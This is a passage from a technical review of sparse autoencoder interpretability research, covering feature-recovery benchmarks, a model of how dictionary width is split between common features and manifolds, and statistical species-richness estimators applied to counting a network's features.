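Matching Pursuit SAEs were another case of good reconstruction with poor feature recovery, even though their reconstruction error was the lowest. They select latents one at a time, each time picking the one that best fits the part of the input not yet reconstructed. As the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more of the variance, but their latents matched the true features less well.

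The benchmark is less informative about how many features a network has. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training dictionaries of 4,096 latents, a quarter of the true number of features, because they assume that dictionaries for language models always have fewer latents than the model has features. The benchmark can't provide evidence for this assumption because it is built into the test. The benchmark also contains no very rare features. Frequencies fall roughly with the square root of rank, more slowly than under Zipf's law. The rarest feature is set to occur about once in 2,000 samples, so it would appear about 100,000 times in the 200 million samples recommended for training an SAE.

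A more direct test of convergence would use a much longer list of features with a Zipf-like tail, and dictionaries both narrower and wider than the list. The benchmark's software can generate 100 million samples from a million features in about four hours. If the most common feature occurred in one sample in ten, the rarest would occur about ten times in that data. This could show whether the number of recovered features stops rising for lack of examples while the number of alive latents keeps rising.

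### What carries over to real networks

Failures on artificial data are more informative than successes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE design that fails on artificial data is unlikely to work on a language model, because every artificial feature has a single fixed direction, as SAEs assume. Their benchmark also reproduces several patterns from real models, such as Matryoshka SAEs having good latents but poor reconstruction. TopK's near-perfect recovery did not carry over to Gemma 2 2B, where handicapped TopK dictionaries again scored close to the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues regard TopK's earlier advantage as a product of the simplified data.

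The exact recovery rates are unlikely to transfer to real networks, because they depend on choices that nobody can check against one. Korznikov and colleagues made their features independent, and they expect correlations to make recovery harder. But their features may also be unusually crowded, which would make recovery harder than in a real network. A typical feature overlaps its nearest neighbour by roughly 0.35, compared with 0.15 in SynthSAEBench. SynthSAEBench estimates that its overlap is similar to that of a billion features in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. The ranking of SAE designs is also unsettled. Matryoshka SAEs came first at recovering feature directions in the original SynthSAEBench results, but last when Korznikov and colleagues ran their own SAEs on the benchmark. The two groups used different training settings and different similarity scores.

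A deeper problem is that the generating list may not match what a network would represent. The vectors in these tests come from a formula, not from a network that has learned which properties to keep. Given the same 16,384 properties, a trained network might drop the least useful ones, as the toy network of Elhage and colleagues did, or merge some that usually occur together. Sharkey made a related point in a later review of the 2022 work, that SAEs find directions that can be separated, which are not necessarily the ones the network treats as distinct.

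The same vectors can also have more than one reasonable description. In SynthSAEBench, the strength of "golden retriever" rises and falls with that of "dog", so a dictionary whose "golden retriever" latent absorbed "dog" would reconstruct the data almost as well with fewer active latents. This dictionary scores lower because the benchmark's list of features has separate entries for "dog" and "golden retriever". For a real network, there is no such list to check which description is right.

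## A model of how width is shared between common and rare features

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath model how a dictionary divides its width between finding new features and splitting old ones more finely. Their model predicts how many features an ideal dictionary of a given width would find. The prediction depends on two exponents that researchers have tried to measure.

### Dividing a fixed number of latents

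Suppose an SAE has $N$ latents and gives $n_i$ of them to feature $i$, which is active on a share $p_i$ of tokens. Let $L(n)$ be the average loss that a feature with $n$ latents causes when it is active, counting both reconstruction error and sparsity penalty. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i p_i\,L(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

The best dictionary puts each latent where it lowers this sum the most. Suppose a common feature is active on 8% of tokens and a rare one on 1%, and that $n$ latents reduce a feature's loss to $1/(n+1)$. The common feature's first four latents lower the sum by 0.040, 0.013, 0.007 and 0.004, while the rare feature's first latent lowers it by 0.005. The common feature therefore gets three latents before the rare one gets any. If one latent could represent the common feature completely, the second latent would go to the rare feature.

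The loss splits into a separate term for each feature only if each latent responds to a single feature and the directions of different features are at right angles. These strong assumptions rule out superposition, composed latents, absorption and hedging. The model also assumes that training finds the best allocation, so it ignores the shortage of examples for very rare features.

### When one latent is enough

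If every feature has a single direction, the best dictionary simply represents the $N$ most frequent features. When frequency is proportional to $1/i^{1+\alpha}$, the features it leaves out contribute a loss of

$$\sum_{i>N} \frac{C}{i^{1+\alpha}} \approx \frac{C}{\alpha}\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

With α = 0.5, a dictionary 100 times as wide finds 100 times as many features and cuts this part of the loss to a tenth.

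The reasoning comes from research on why language models improve predictably as they grow. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that networks learn discrete pieces of knowledge and skill, called quanta, in order of how often each is useful. If the frequencies of use follow a power law, so does the loss.

In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, Brill (2024) let each piece take up a variable amount of a network's capacity and worked out the best way to divide that capacity. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath adapted this calculation to divide an SAE's latents instead.

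### When features are manifolds

A feature manifold can make use of many latents. Suppose its loss falls as $n^{-\beta}$, where a small β means that each further latent helps only a little less than the one before. In the best allocation, one more latent must lower the total loss by the same amount wherever it goes, since otherwise moving a latent would help. The gain from one more latent on feature $i$ is proportional to $p_i\,n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$. Setting this equal for all features gives

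$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}.$$

The last feature that the dictionary finds is the one whose share comes to about one latent. If that feature has rank $D$, then $n_i \approx (D/i)^{\gamma}$, and the total width is

$$N \approx D^{\gamma} \sum_{i=1}^{D} i^{-\gamma}.$$

If α is below β, then γ is below 1 and the sum grows as $D^{1-\gamma}$. The two powers of $D$ multiply to $D$, so the number of features found is a constant fraction of the width, roughly $(\beta-\alpha)/(1+\beta)$.

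If β is below α, then γ is above 1 and the sum approaches a constant. The width then grows as $D^{\gamma}$, which means that

$$D \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath call this regime pathological because most of the extra latents go to manifolds the dictionary has already found. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, and a dictionary 100 times as wide finds only about 25 times as many features. In a very wide dictionary, about a third of all latents would go to the most common feature and an eighth to the next. They also report a simulation in which 100 million latents find only 3 million features.

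The table shows how many times more features a dictionary finds when its width grows 100-fold. When one latent is active at a time, β is 2 for a circle, such as the one the weekdays form, and 0.2 for a ten-dimensional surface.

| | β = 0.05 | β = 0.2 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 | 81 | 100 | 100 |
| α = 0.5 | 25 | 40 | 100 |
| α = 1 | 11 | 16 | 100 |

The number of features found keeps rising even in the worst case because the model contains infinitely many features. With finitely many, that number would level off, but the number of alive latents could keep growing as the dictionary divided the manifolds further.

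A single manifold is enough to produce the slow regime. Suppose the most common feature is a manifold with β = 0.05, every other feature needs one latent, and α is 0.5. As the dictionary widens, the manifold takes up nearly all the new latents, and the number of discovered features again grows only as $N^{0.7}$.

The model's loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$ in the proportional regime and as $N^{-\beta}$ in the slow one, so fitting a width exponent gives only the smaller of the two. The GPT-4 exponent of about 0.2 could therefore be α, from the proportional regime, or β, from the slow one.

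### Whether SAEs keep dividing manifolds

To measure β, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath trained SAEs on one artificial manifold at a time. Some of these manifolds were hollow spheres centered on the origin. The loss fell slowly on the spheres, and SAEs trained on the higher-dimensional ones used at least 10,000 latents without reaching a plateau. For spheres in six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05.

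That value may be too low for the model's purposes. The loss includes the sparsity penalty, most of which would remain even if every point on the sphere had a latent pointing exactly at it. A constant remainder makes the measured slope shallower but doesn't change where adding the next latent would reduce the loss most. If the part of the loss that latents can remove fell with an exponent of 0.3, and α were still 0.5, a dictionary 100 times as wide would find 54 times as many features instead of 25 times as many.

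The results changed when the features also varied in intensity. With points at distances between 0.5 and 2 from the origin, the loss stopped falling after about two latents per dimension. The SAE had probably learned a set of axes, with two latents for each axis because a latent's activation cannot be negative. An eight-dimensional feature would then take about 16 latents no matter how wide the dictionary became, and any further latents could go to other features.

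Michaud, Gorton and McGrath consider varying intensity more realistic, and they say this result is probably the strongest argument against the slow regime. They are less sure about low-dimensional manifolds that ripple through many dimensions of the activation space.

They also looked for signs of tiling, in which many latents each cover a small patch of a manifold. If a manifold is densely tiled, the latents for neighbouring patches should have nearly identical directions. In Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, latents were closer to their nearest neighbours than random directions would be, but few were extremely close.

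Some of these dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents with a similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. The researchers examined one dictionary, with about 262,000 latents, and found that all of those neighbours were dead on a sample of more than 250 million tokens. Many of the surviving latents responded to single digits or letters. The researchers wondered whether the SAE had begun to tile a manifold during training and then stopped using some of the tiles.

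A dictionary for the image model Inception-v1 contained a meaningful share of near-duplicate latents. The sparsity penalty does little to discourage duplicates, so these latents may not have been covering different parts of a continuous feature.

The search for near-duplicates works best for manifolds with few dimensions, which are the least likely to cause the slow regime. If 1,000 latents were scattered over a sphere in eight dimensions, each would typically have a similarity of about 0.88 to its nearest neighbour. With 10,000 latents, the similarity would be about 0.94. Latents that tile such a feature would therefore produce an excess of similarities around 0.9, not near-duplicates.

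### Manifolds in a language model

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied manifolds in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, including those for temperature, age, colour and the calendar year. They trained SAEs of five designs, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. For each manifold, they selected latents one at a time, always taking the one that explained the most remaining variance. The explained variance kept rising well after the number of selected latents had passed the number of dimensions that the manifold occupies, which would not have happened if the SAE had used a small set of axes.

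*Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by the interpretability company Goodfire of its own study, describes three ways latents can represent a manifold. In compact capture, a small set of latents serves as axes for the whole manifold. In shattering, each point has its own latent. In dilution, which the researchers found in real SAEs, each latent covers a region and the regions overlap. On the manifold for years, for example, some latents fire on years with a particular final digit, and others carry information about the decade.

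Dilution makes a count of latents higher than a count of features, but it does not establish the slow regime. Some excess is expected, because even a set of axes needs two latents per dimension. Dilution also depends on how many latents can be active. In artificial data with 48 manifolds, Bhalla and colleagues found that dictionaries of 512 latents came closest to compact capture with about four latents active, and moved towards dilution when more could be active.

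Their results also weaken the evidence from near-duplicates. They took the three latents that best represented each of three manifolds (colours, weekdays and temperature) and tried to recover the groups without using the labels. They could separate the groups by measuring which latents fire together or avoid firing together, but not by comparing the latents' directions. A dictionary could therefore spread a manifold over many latents even though few of them point in similar directions.

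The shape of the activations indirectly supports tiling. Zaher and colleagues found that a single measure of curvature accounted for 93% of the variation in the width exponent across the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. Measures of shape also predicted the exponent at held-out layers better than layer depth did. Such a close link to curvature would be surprising if the exponent depended only on how quickly feature frequencies fall.

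But these measures describe all of a layer's activations together, not individual features. When more features are active at once in a layer, its activations might also have a more complicated shape. Zaher and colleagues attribute much of curvature's predictive power to the error that curvature leaves behind, which lowers the fitted exponent.

A more direct test would count the latents that respond to one known manifold, such as the years, in dictionaries of several widths. The number of these latents should grow in proportion to the width in the slow regime and more slowly, as $N^{\gamma}$, in the proportional regime. If the loss reaches a plateau, the number should stop growing.

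Existing comparisons across widths give mixed hints. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the number of latents for San Francisco grew by roughly the same factor as the number of alive latents, as the slow regime predicts, but these latents may not belong to a manifold. In GPT-2 Small, Bussmann and Leask's pool of novel latents grew 28-fold while the width grew 32-fold. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the number of features should have grown only about 11-fold. The faster growth would favour the proportional regime if each novel latent were a new feature, but a few latents spread thinly over a high-dimensional manifold could also count as novel.

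### How quickly feature frequencies fall

To estimate α, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath ranked the latents of Gemma Scope dictionaries by firing frequency. A power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes. Between ranks 100 and 10,000, the slope was −0.74 for a dictionary of about 16,000 latents and −0.57 for one of about 32,000. In the first version of their paper, they infer that α would be about 0.5 to 0.7 if each latent matched one feature.

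This does not follow from the paper's formula. If frequency is proportional to $1/i^{1+\alpha}$, the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, so the two dictionaries give α = −0.26 and α = −0.43. An α of 0.5 to 0.7 is well above a β of 0.05 and implies the slow regime, but a negative α is below every positive β, so the number of features found would grow as fast as the width.

However, a slope this shallow cannot continue indefinitely, because the frequencies of all features add up to the average number of features active on a token. Suppose 16,384 features follow a slope of −0.74 and 50 of them are active on average. Extending the same line to 1.6 billion features would raise the average to about 1,100. With a slope of −0.57, it would be about 7,100, three times the number of dimensions in a layer of Gemma 2 2B.

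The slope must therefore either become steeper than −1 at some point, or the list of features must end. The shallow slopes are compatible with a finite list, but they come from dictionaries too narrow to show where it would end.

They may also reveal little about the features themselves. With α = 0.5, the most common feature is about 32,000 times as frequent as the one at rank 1,000. With β = 0.05, it would receive about 19,000 times as many latents. If only one of a feature's latents fired at a time, each latent of the common feature would fire just 1.6 times as often as each latent of the rarer one. Tiling can thus make a steep decline in feature frequencies look almost flat when latents are ranked by how often they fire, and absorption also flattens the ranking.

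A text-retrieval model, which turns texts into vectors for search, shows a similar pattern. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 32,768 latents on three such models and plotted the latents' frequencies for one of them. The top-ranked latents fired very widely, and the frequencies of the rest fell less steeply with rank than word frequencies do. Since word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law (α = 0), this also suggests a negative α over much of the range.

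Frequency falls more steeply with rank in image models. *Visual Words Meet BM25* (2026) ranks latents by the share of images in which they fire, and reports exponents between 1.20 and 2.32 across seven datasets. A larger exponent means that frequency falls faster and the tail is lighter, although the paper describes these distributions as more heavy-tailed than language. Several of the datasets cover a single subject, such as birds or cars, and may contain few rare features. The method also counts a latent at most once per image, so the exponents are not directly comparable with those for text.

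Two other estimates do not use SAEs. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath suggest, as a highly speculative option, that if features are the same thing as quanta, α might equal the exponent at which a language model's loss falls as the model grows. Published values of that exponent include 0.07 and 0.34.

Brill derives α from theory by linking neighbouring data points at random whenever the same function applies to both. At the critical density of links, cluster sizes follow a power law with α = 1 if the data has at least six dimensions. For a network with ReLU units, the model also gives β = 1, which is exactly on the boundary between the two regimes.

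| Basis of the estimate | α |
|---|---|
| Gemma Scope latents, about 16,000 | −0.26 |
| Gemma Scope latents, about 32,000 | −0.43 |
| Latents in image models, counted per image | 0.20 to 1.32 |
| Loss of language models as they grow | 0.07 to 0.34 |
| Brill's theory of random clusters | 1 |

All the positive values in the table are above 0.05, so they would all put SAEs in the slow regime if manifolds in real networks behaved like hollow spheres. If manifolds instead soon stop taking up more latents, as they did when intensity varied, none of these values would put SAEs in that regime. A better measurement of how SAEs represent real manifolds would therefore help more in determining the regime than a more precise estimate of α.

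## Statistical estimation of features not yet seen

Since the 1940s, statisticians have developed ways to estimate how many kinds of things a sample has missed. These methods use only the counts of each kind in the sample, especially the rare ones, so they don't need a value for α. They could in principle estimate how many features a dictionary has missed. No published study appears to have applied them to SAE latents or to any other features inside a neural network.

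### Corbet's butterflies

In a classic example retold by Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2016) in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, the naturalist Corbet spent two years in the early 1940s trapping butterflies in Malaya and counted how many species he had caught once, twice and so on.

| Times caught | Species | Times caught | Species | Times caught | Species |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 118 | 6 | 22 | 11 | 12 |
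| 2 | 74 | 7 | 20 | 12 | 14 |
| 3 | 44 | 8 | 19 | 13 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 | 9 | 20 | 14 | 12 |
| 5 | 29 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 6 |

Corbet asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years of trapping would bring. The answer depends on the species not yet caught, for which the table has no entry. Three standard methods estimate different things about these unseen species. All assume that each butterfly is an independent draw from an unchanging population.

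The Good-Turing estimate gives the probability that the next butterfly will belong to a new species. Suppose Corbet removed one butterfly at random from his collection. Its species would disappear from the collection only if he had caught it just once. The share of butterflies that are the only one of their species is therefore a good estimate of the chance that one more butterfly would add a species. With $f_1$ species caught once among $n$ butterflies, this share is $f_1/n$. The species in the table account for 2,029 butterflies, which gives 118/2,029, or 5.8%. (Corbet also caught commoner species that the table leaves out, so the figure for his whole collection would be lower.)

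This estimate is reliable even if nobody knows how common the species are. Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, shows that its mean squared error is at most about 0.61/n, so the typical error here is at most 1.7 percentage points. In *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024), Lee and Böhme searched automatically for better formulas and reduced the mean squared error by only about a fifth. But the estimate applies only to the next butterfly, and it doesn't show whether the 5.8% is split among fifty unseen species or fifty thousand.

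### Forecasting further discoveries

The Good-Toulmin formula answers Corbet's question directly. Suppose a species turns up λ times on average in two years. The chance that Corbet misses it in the first two years but catches it in the next two is

$$e^{-\lambda}(1-e^{-\lambda}) = \lambda e^{-\lambda} - \frac{\lambda^2}{2}e^{-\lambda} + \frac{\lambda^3}{6}e^{-\lambda} - \dots$$

The terms on the right are the chances of catching the species exactly once, exactly twice, exactly three times and so on. Added up over all species, they are the expected values of the numbers in Corbet's table. If $t$ is the amount of further trapping divided by the amount already done, the expected number of new species is

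$$U(t) = t f_1 - t^2 f_2 + t^3 f_3 - \dots$$

For two more years, $t = 1$ and the sum 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … comes to 75. For one more year, it is about 45.

The formula becomes unreliable when the new sample is larger than the old one, because the powers of $t$ then grow fast. For four more years ($t = 2$), it predicts 8,388 new species, but leaving out the six species caught 15 times changes the prediction to −188,220. Orlitsky and colleagues stabilise the formula by gradually shrinking the later terms. One of their versions predicts about 120 new species for the same period.

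They also prove that the longest reliable forecast, measured as a multiple of the sample size, grows only with the logarithm of the sample size, and that no method can do better for every possible set of frequencies. Increasing a sample from a million observations to a billion would therefore raise that multiple by only half.

### A minimum for the number unseen

Chao's formula estimates the smallest number of unseen species that is consistent with the counts:

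$$f_0 \ge \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

If every species turned up λ times on average, the expected numbers caught zero times, once and twice would be in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2, so $f_0$ would equal $f_1^2/2f_2$. When some species are rarer than others, the true number is higher, so the formula gives a minimum. For Corbet's table, that minimum is 118²/(2 × 74), or about 94 unseen species. The forecast of 120 new species in four more years exceeds it.

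*The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies the formula to music, notes that it works for any distribution of frequencies. According to *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* (2025), the formula gives an unbiased estimate of the true number, not just a minimum, if all the unseen species are equally common.

Chao's minimum can be far too low. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example with 15 answers from a language model to the same question. The answers had six different meanings, of which three occurred once and two occurred twice. The researchers assumed that the model could also give 21 other meanings, each with a probability of 1%. The Good-Turing estimate put the chance that the next answer would have a new meaning at 20%, close to the true 21%. Chao's formula gave a minimum of 2.25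 unseen meanings, when there were 21.

No formula can set an upper limit on the number of species from the counts alone. If Malaya had a million more species, all so rare that Corbet was unlikely ever to trap one, his table would look the same. Orlitsky and colleagues note that methods for estimating the total number of species therefore assume a known minimum frequency. For a neural network, that would mean assuming how rare the rarest feature can be.

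### When one observation contains many features

A butterfly belongs to one species, but a token can have dozens of features. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019), in *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models*, adapt the Good-Turing estimate to this case. In their model, feature $j$ is present in each observation with its own unknown probability $p_j$. These probabilities don't have to add up to 1. Their sum, $W$, is the average number of features per observation. If $K_1$ features have appeared in exactly one of $n$ observations, the expected number of new features in the next observation is about

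$$\hat{M} = \frac{K_1}{n}.$$

The formula looks the same as before, but it now gives an expected number instead of a probability, so the result can exceed 1. If 200 features have each appeared exactly once in the first ten tokens, about 20 new features should appear on the next token. After 10 million tokens, with 2,000 features seen exactly once, the estimate is 0.0002 new features per token, or one every 5,000 tokens.

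Ayed and colleagues suggest using the estimate to decide when to stop collecting data. A geneticist, for example, could keep sequencing genomes until the expected number of new variants in the next genome falls below a chosen threshold.

They prove that the mean squared error is at most about $2W/n$ and that no other estimator can do much better in the worst case. With $W = 50$ features per token and $n = 10$ million tokens, the bound allows a typical error of 0.003, which is larger than the estimate of 0.0002. The actual error would usually be far smaller, but the bound is of little use once discoveries become rare.

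The model assumes that both observations and features are independent. Related features often occur together, which makes the estimate less precise but leaves its average unchanged. Dependence between tokens is a bigger problem. A latent for the name of a scientific journal might fire 20 times in one article and nowhere else in the sample. It wouldn't count towards $K_1$, although those 20 firings are only one independent piece of evidence. Treating each document as one observation mostly solves this.

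Chao's formula also has a version for observations that contain many items. It counts how many observations contain an item and ignores repeats within an observation. With $m$ observations, the minimum number of unseen items is

$$\frac{m-1}{m}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}.$$

*Knowing when to stop* (2025) uses this kind of data to judge how complete a catalogue of medieval chants is. Each source contains many chants, and the researchers count how many sources contain each one.

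### Why a long tail keeps producing discoveries

Suppose feature frequencies follow the power law $p_i = C/i^{1+\alpha}$. In a sample of $N$ tokens, a feature will probably appear if its expected number of occurrences, $Np_i$, is above 1. This is true of every feature whose rank is below

$$i \approx (CN)^{1/(1+\alpha)}.$$

The number of features found therefore grows as a power of the sample size. With α = 0.5, the exponent is 2/3, so a thousand times as much text reveals a hundred times as many features. With α = 1, it reveals 32 times as many. Under Zipf's law (α = 0), discoveries grow almost in proportion to the text. The number of different words in a text grows in the same way, which linguists call Heaps' law.

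*Scaling laws in complex component systems as consequences of heterogeneous sampling* (2026) gives the expected number of features found as the sum of $1 - e^{-Np_i}$ over all features. The table applies this formula to an infinite list of features and to a list of one million. In both lists, α = 0.5 and the most common feature is active on one token in ten.

| Tokens | Found, endless list | Found, list of 1 million | Share of found features seen only once, list of 1 million |
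|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5,800 | 5,600 | 65% |
| 100 million | 124,000 | 104,000 | 60% |
| 1 billion | 577,000 | 380,000 | 50% |
| 10 billion | 2.7 million | 889,000 | 19% |
| 100 billion | 12.4 million | 1.0 million | Almost 0% |

With the endless list, the share of features seen only once stays at about 67% however large the sample grows. This suggests a test for convergence. If the share keeps falling as the sample grows, the list is probably finite, but if it stays level, there is no sign that the list ends. The test needs a large sample, because at a million tokens the endless and finite lists are almost indistinguishable.

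### More text, more seeds or more width

The table assumes that researchers notice every feature present on every token, but they see only latents. They can collect more latents in three ways, each of which lets them answer a different question.

| What increases | One observation | What an estimate could count | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | A token or document | Latents of one dictionary that have yet to fire | Every feature without a latent |
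| Seeds | A training run | Distinct latents that the same training method could produce at the same width | Features that no run at that width would learn |
| Width | A dictionary of a new width | The growth of discoveries over the tested widths | Features beyond the range where the fitted curve holds |

Running more text through a fixed dictionary can never reveal more items than the dictionary has latents. A feature without its own latent either stays in the residual or activates latents that stand for something else, so it never joins the list. Even unlimited text could add only the latents that have not fired yet, such as the 168 in Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary. The estimators could still help researchers estimate how many of the latents they count as dead are merely rare. That matters most for dictionaries like the widest one for Claude 3 Sonnet, in which about 22 million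 latents count as dead.

Training more dictionaries with different seeds can reveal more latents than one dictionary has room for. The estimate would then be of the number of distinct latents that the training method could produce at that width, which can be much lower than the number of features. On data with unequal frequencies, for example, Korznikov and colleagues' TopK dictionaries recovered only about 1,400 of 3,200 features. If several runs all recovered the same common features, no feature would appear in only one run, and Chao's formula would estimate that nothing was missing, although about 1,800 features were.

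The estimators don't work across dictionary widths, because dictionaries of different widths are not repeated samples from the same population. In the model by Michaud and colleagues, when every feature needs only one latent, the best dictionary contains the most common features up to its width. With dictionaries of 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 latents, 2,000 features would appear only in the widest and 1,000 would appear in exactly two. Chao's formula then gives a minimum of about 1,300 unseen features. It would give the same answer whether the network had 4,001 features or 4 billion, because the counts depend only on the widths the researcher chose. In real dictionaries, a latent that appears only in the wider dictionary also may not represent a new feature, since Leask and colleagues found that some of the extra latents are new descriptions of what the narrower dictionary already represented.

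A better design would be to train several seeds at each of several widths and estimate how many distinct latents the method could produce at each width. Totals that levelled off as the width grew would be evidence for convergence, but if they kept rising, the cause could still be splitting.

### An illustration with nine training runs

The calculation below shows how the seed version would work. It is only an illustration, because it counts latents and not features.

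The nine dictionaries that Paulo and Belrose compared contain about 103,000 latents that appear in only one run, or about 35% of each dictionary. Dividing that number by the nine runs, as Ayed and colleagues do, gives an estimate of about 11,500 latents in a tenth run that none of the first nine had.

Chao's formula also uses the number of latents that appear in exactly two runs. The 42% overlap between two runs limits this number. At most 26% of a run's latents can have a counterpart in exactly one other run. If the share were higher, the average overlap would fall below 42% even if all the other matched latents appeared in all nine runs. The table shows the result for this maximum and for two lower shares.

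| Share of a run's latents found in exactly one other run | Latents found in exactly two runs | Minimum number of unseen latents |
|---|---|---|
| 26% (the maximum) | 39,000 | 120,000 |
| 10% | 15,000 | 320,000 |
| 5% | 7,400 | 640,000 |

Even in the top row, the nine runs would have found about 155,000 distinct latents out of at least 277,000, or at most 56% of those the training method could produce. If Paulo and Belrose are right that the share of unmatched latents never falls below some positive constant, there is no finite total, and the minimum would keep rising with more runs.

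These figures are very uncertain. Vipulanandan and colleagues warn that such estimates are unstable when the sample is small and most items have appeared only once. The sample here is nine runs, and at least two thirds of the distinct latents appear in only one of them. The runs also used the same text in the same order, so the estimate covers only the variation from different starting points.

Gerasimov and colleagues have better data for this purpose because they measured how often features reappeared across 96 dictionaries. Chao's formula requires the counts behind those measurements, but the researchers used their data to study stability and did not estimate the total number of features.

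The closest published uses of these estimators in AI concern the inputs and outputs of language models. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) estimates how many different meanings a model's answers could have. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, use Chao's formula to estimate how many useful prompt fragments their search has yet to find. They stress that the estimate covers only fragments their own sampling method could still produce. Estimates based on different random seeds have the same limit.

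### Deciding when two latents are the same

Corbet could tell whether two butterflies belonged to the same species, but researchers have to choose how similar two latents must be to count as the same, and the estimate depends heavily on that threshold. At a threshold of 1, practically no two latents would match, so every latent would appear in only one run and Chao's formula would give an infinite number unseen. At a very low threshold, all latents would match and the formula would give zero unseen. In tests by Gerasimov and colleagues, raising the threshold left fewer latents that recurred in nearly every run and more that recurred in almost none, for every type of SAE they compared.

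The method of pairing matters much less. Replacing the simple search for the most similar latent with the Hungarian algorithm produced almost the same matched latents.

A threshold can also make the count depend on the order in which a researcher checks the latents. Suppose three latents lie in a plane, at 0, 40 and 80 degrees. Neighbours have a similarity of 0.77 and match at the usual threshold of 0.7, but the outer two have a similarity of only 0.17. A researcher who starts with the middle latent and discards everything that matches it is left with one latent, but starting with an outer latent leaves two. Gerasimov and colleagues used a procedure of this kind to build their pool of distinct latents from several runs.

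Even if latents were matched perfectly consistently across runs, Chao's formula would still estimate the number of latents rather than features. For example, when runs divide the circle of weekdays along different axes, the combined list can contain up to seven directions that don't match each other at the 0.7 threshold, and the formula would count them as seven species. Manifolds with more dimensions could contain many more such directions, so a large estimate from seeds may reflect the many ways to describe a few features.

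### Unequal chances of detection

The formulas allow for rare species being harder to catch. They assume only that a given species' chance of turning up stays the same from sample to sample. But the more these chances differ between species, the further Chao's minimum falls below the true number.

Across training runs with different seeds, the chance that a latent appears depends on much more than how often it fires. Lim and colleagues used six statistics from a single training run to predict which latents would recur. Given a stable latent and an unstable one, the six statistics together ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time, compared with 61% for firing frequency alone and 50% for guessing. Two latents that fire equally often can therefore have very different chances of appearing in the next run. Some features may have no chance of appearing, for example because the training text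 contains too few examples of them, and the counts give no evidence of these features.

For text, the formulas rely on how often each latent fires. Absorption can make the latent for a common feature fire so rarely that it is counted among the latents seen only once.

*Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that the least-used latents fire even more rarely than a power law would predict, so extending a power law fitted to the more common latents would overestimate how often the rare ones fire. The drop might mean that the network's features thin out at this point, or it might come from the dictionary, which has few examples from which to learn rare features.

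### A cluster of rare latents that may be an artefact

The estimators depend most on the rarest items, and in a dictionary these are the ones most likely to be artefacts. For example, in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023), Neel Nanda trained a dictionary of 16,384 latents on a one-layer language model. About 60% of the latents formed a separate cluster that fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. They didn't seem to mean anything, and removing them lowered a reconstruction score only from 92% to 91%.

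Nearly all of these roughly 9,800 latents responded to the same pattern. 97.5% of them had an encoder direction with a similarity above 0.95 to the cluster's average, and on one input 95% of the cluster fired at once. Their decoder directions, however, varied widely.

Matching latents by encoder direction would count most of this cluster as one item, while matching by decoder direction could count it as thousands. The cluster also shows how badly the independence assumption can fail, since a single token that activated the whole cluster for the first time would add about 9,300 latents to the list.

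It's unclear what the cluster represents. A second dictionary with a different seed had a cluster with nearly the same average encoder direction, so Nanda guessed that the direction reflected something real about the language model. When Nanda forced a new dictionary to avoid this direction, a cluster formed around another one.

A commenter suggested that the latents were dying. Training adjusts a latent only when it fires, so a useless latent changes more slowly as it becomes rarer. If there is one best direction for firing as seldom as possible, all the dying latents would drift towards it in every run. This would explain why the direction recurs across seeds without representing a feature, and Nanda found it persuasive. But the commenter also expected such latents to become steadily rarer, whereas Nanda had seen them become more common late in training.

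The size of the cluster of ultra-rare latents may be specific to Nanda's dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found a much smaller cluster, about 7% of their dictionary. Nanda used a simpler method than they did to revive inactive latents, and later found a bug in how the training code scaled the decoder directions. A dictionary for a two-layer model had few ultra-rare latents, but some of its latents were completely dead.

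Researchers could test how much these problems matter by running the estimators on artificial data with a known number of features. They could train about 20 dictionaries with different seeds, calculate Chao's minimum at several matching thresholds, and compare it with the number of features that no run found. The minimum should be at or below that number. If it were higher, duplicates, rotated axes or dying latents would have to be inflating it, and a similar figure for a language model would not be evidence of undiscovered features.

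## What a long tail means for a finished catalogue

Researchers can work out roughly how much a partial catalogue would miss even without a reliable estimate of how many features a network has. The share of features missed is very different from the share of feature activity missed.

### Share of the list and share of the activity

In a hypothetical layer with a billion features whose frequencies follow Zipf's law (α = 0), a dictionary with exactly one latent for each of the 12 million most frequent features would list 1.2% of the features but cover 79% of all their firings. Twelve million is about the number of alive latents in the widest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. The 79% is 16.88/21.30, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is 16.88 after 12 million terms and 21.30 after a billion.

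The share of activity depends much less on the unknown total than the share of the list does:

| Features in the layer | Share of features listed | Share of firings covered |
|---|---|---|
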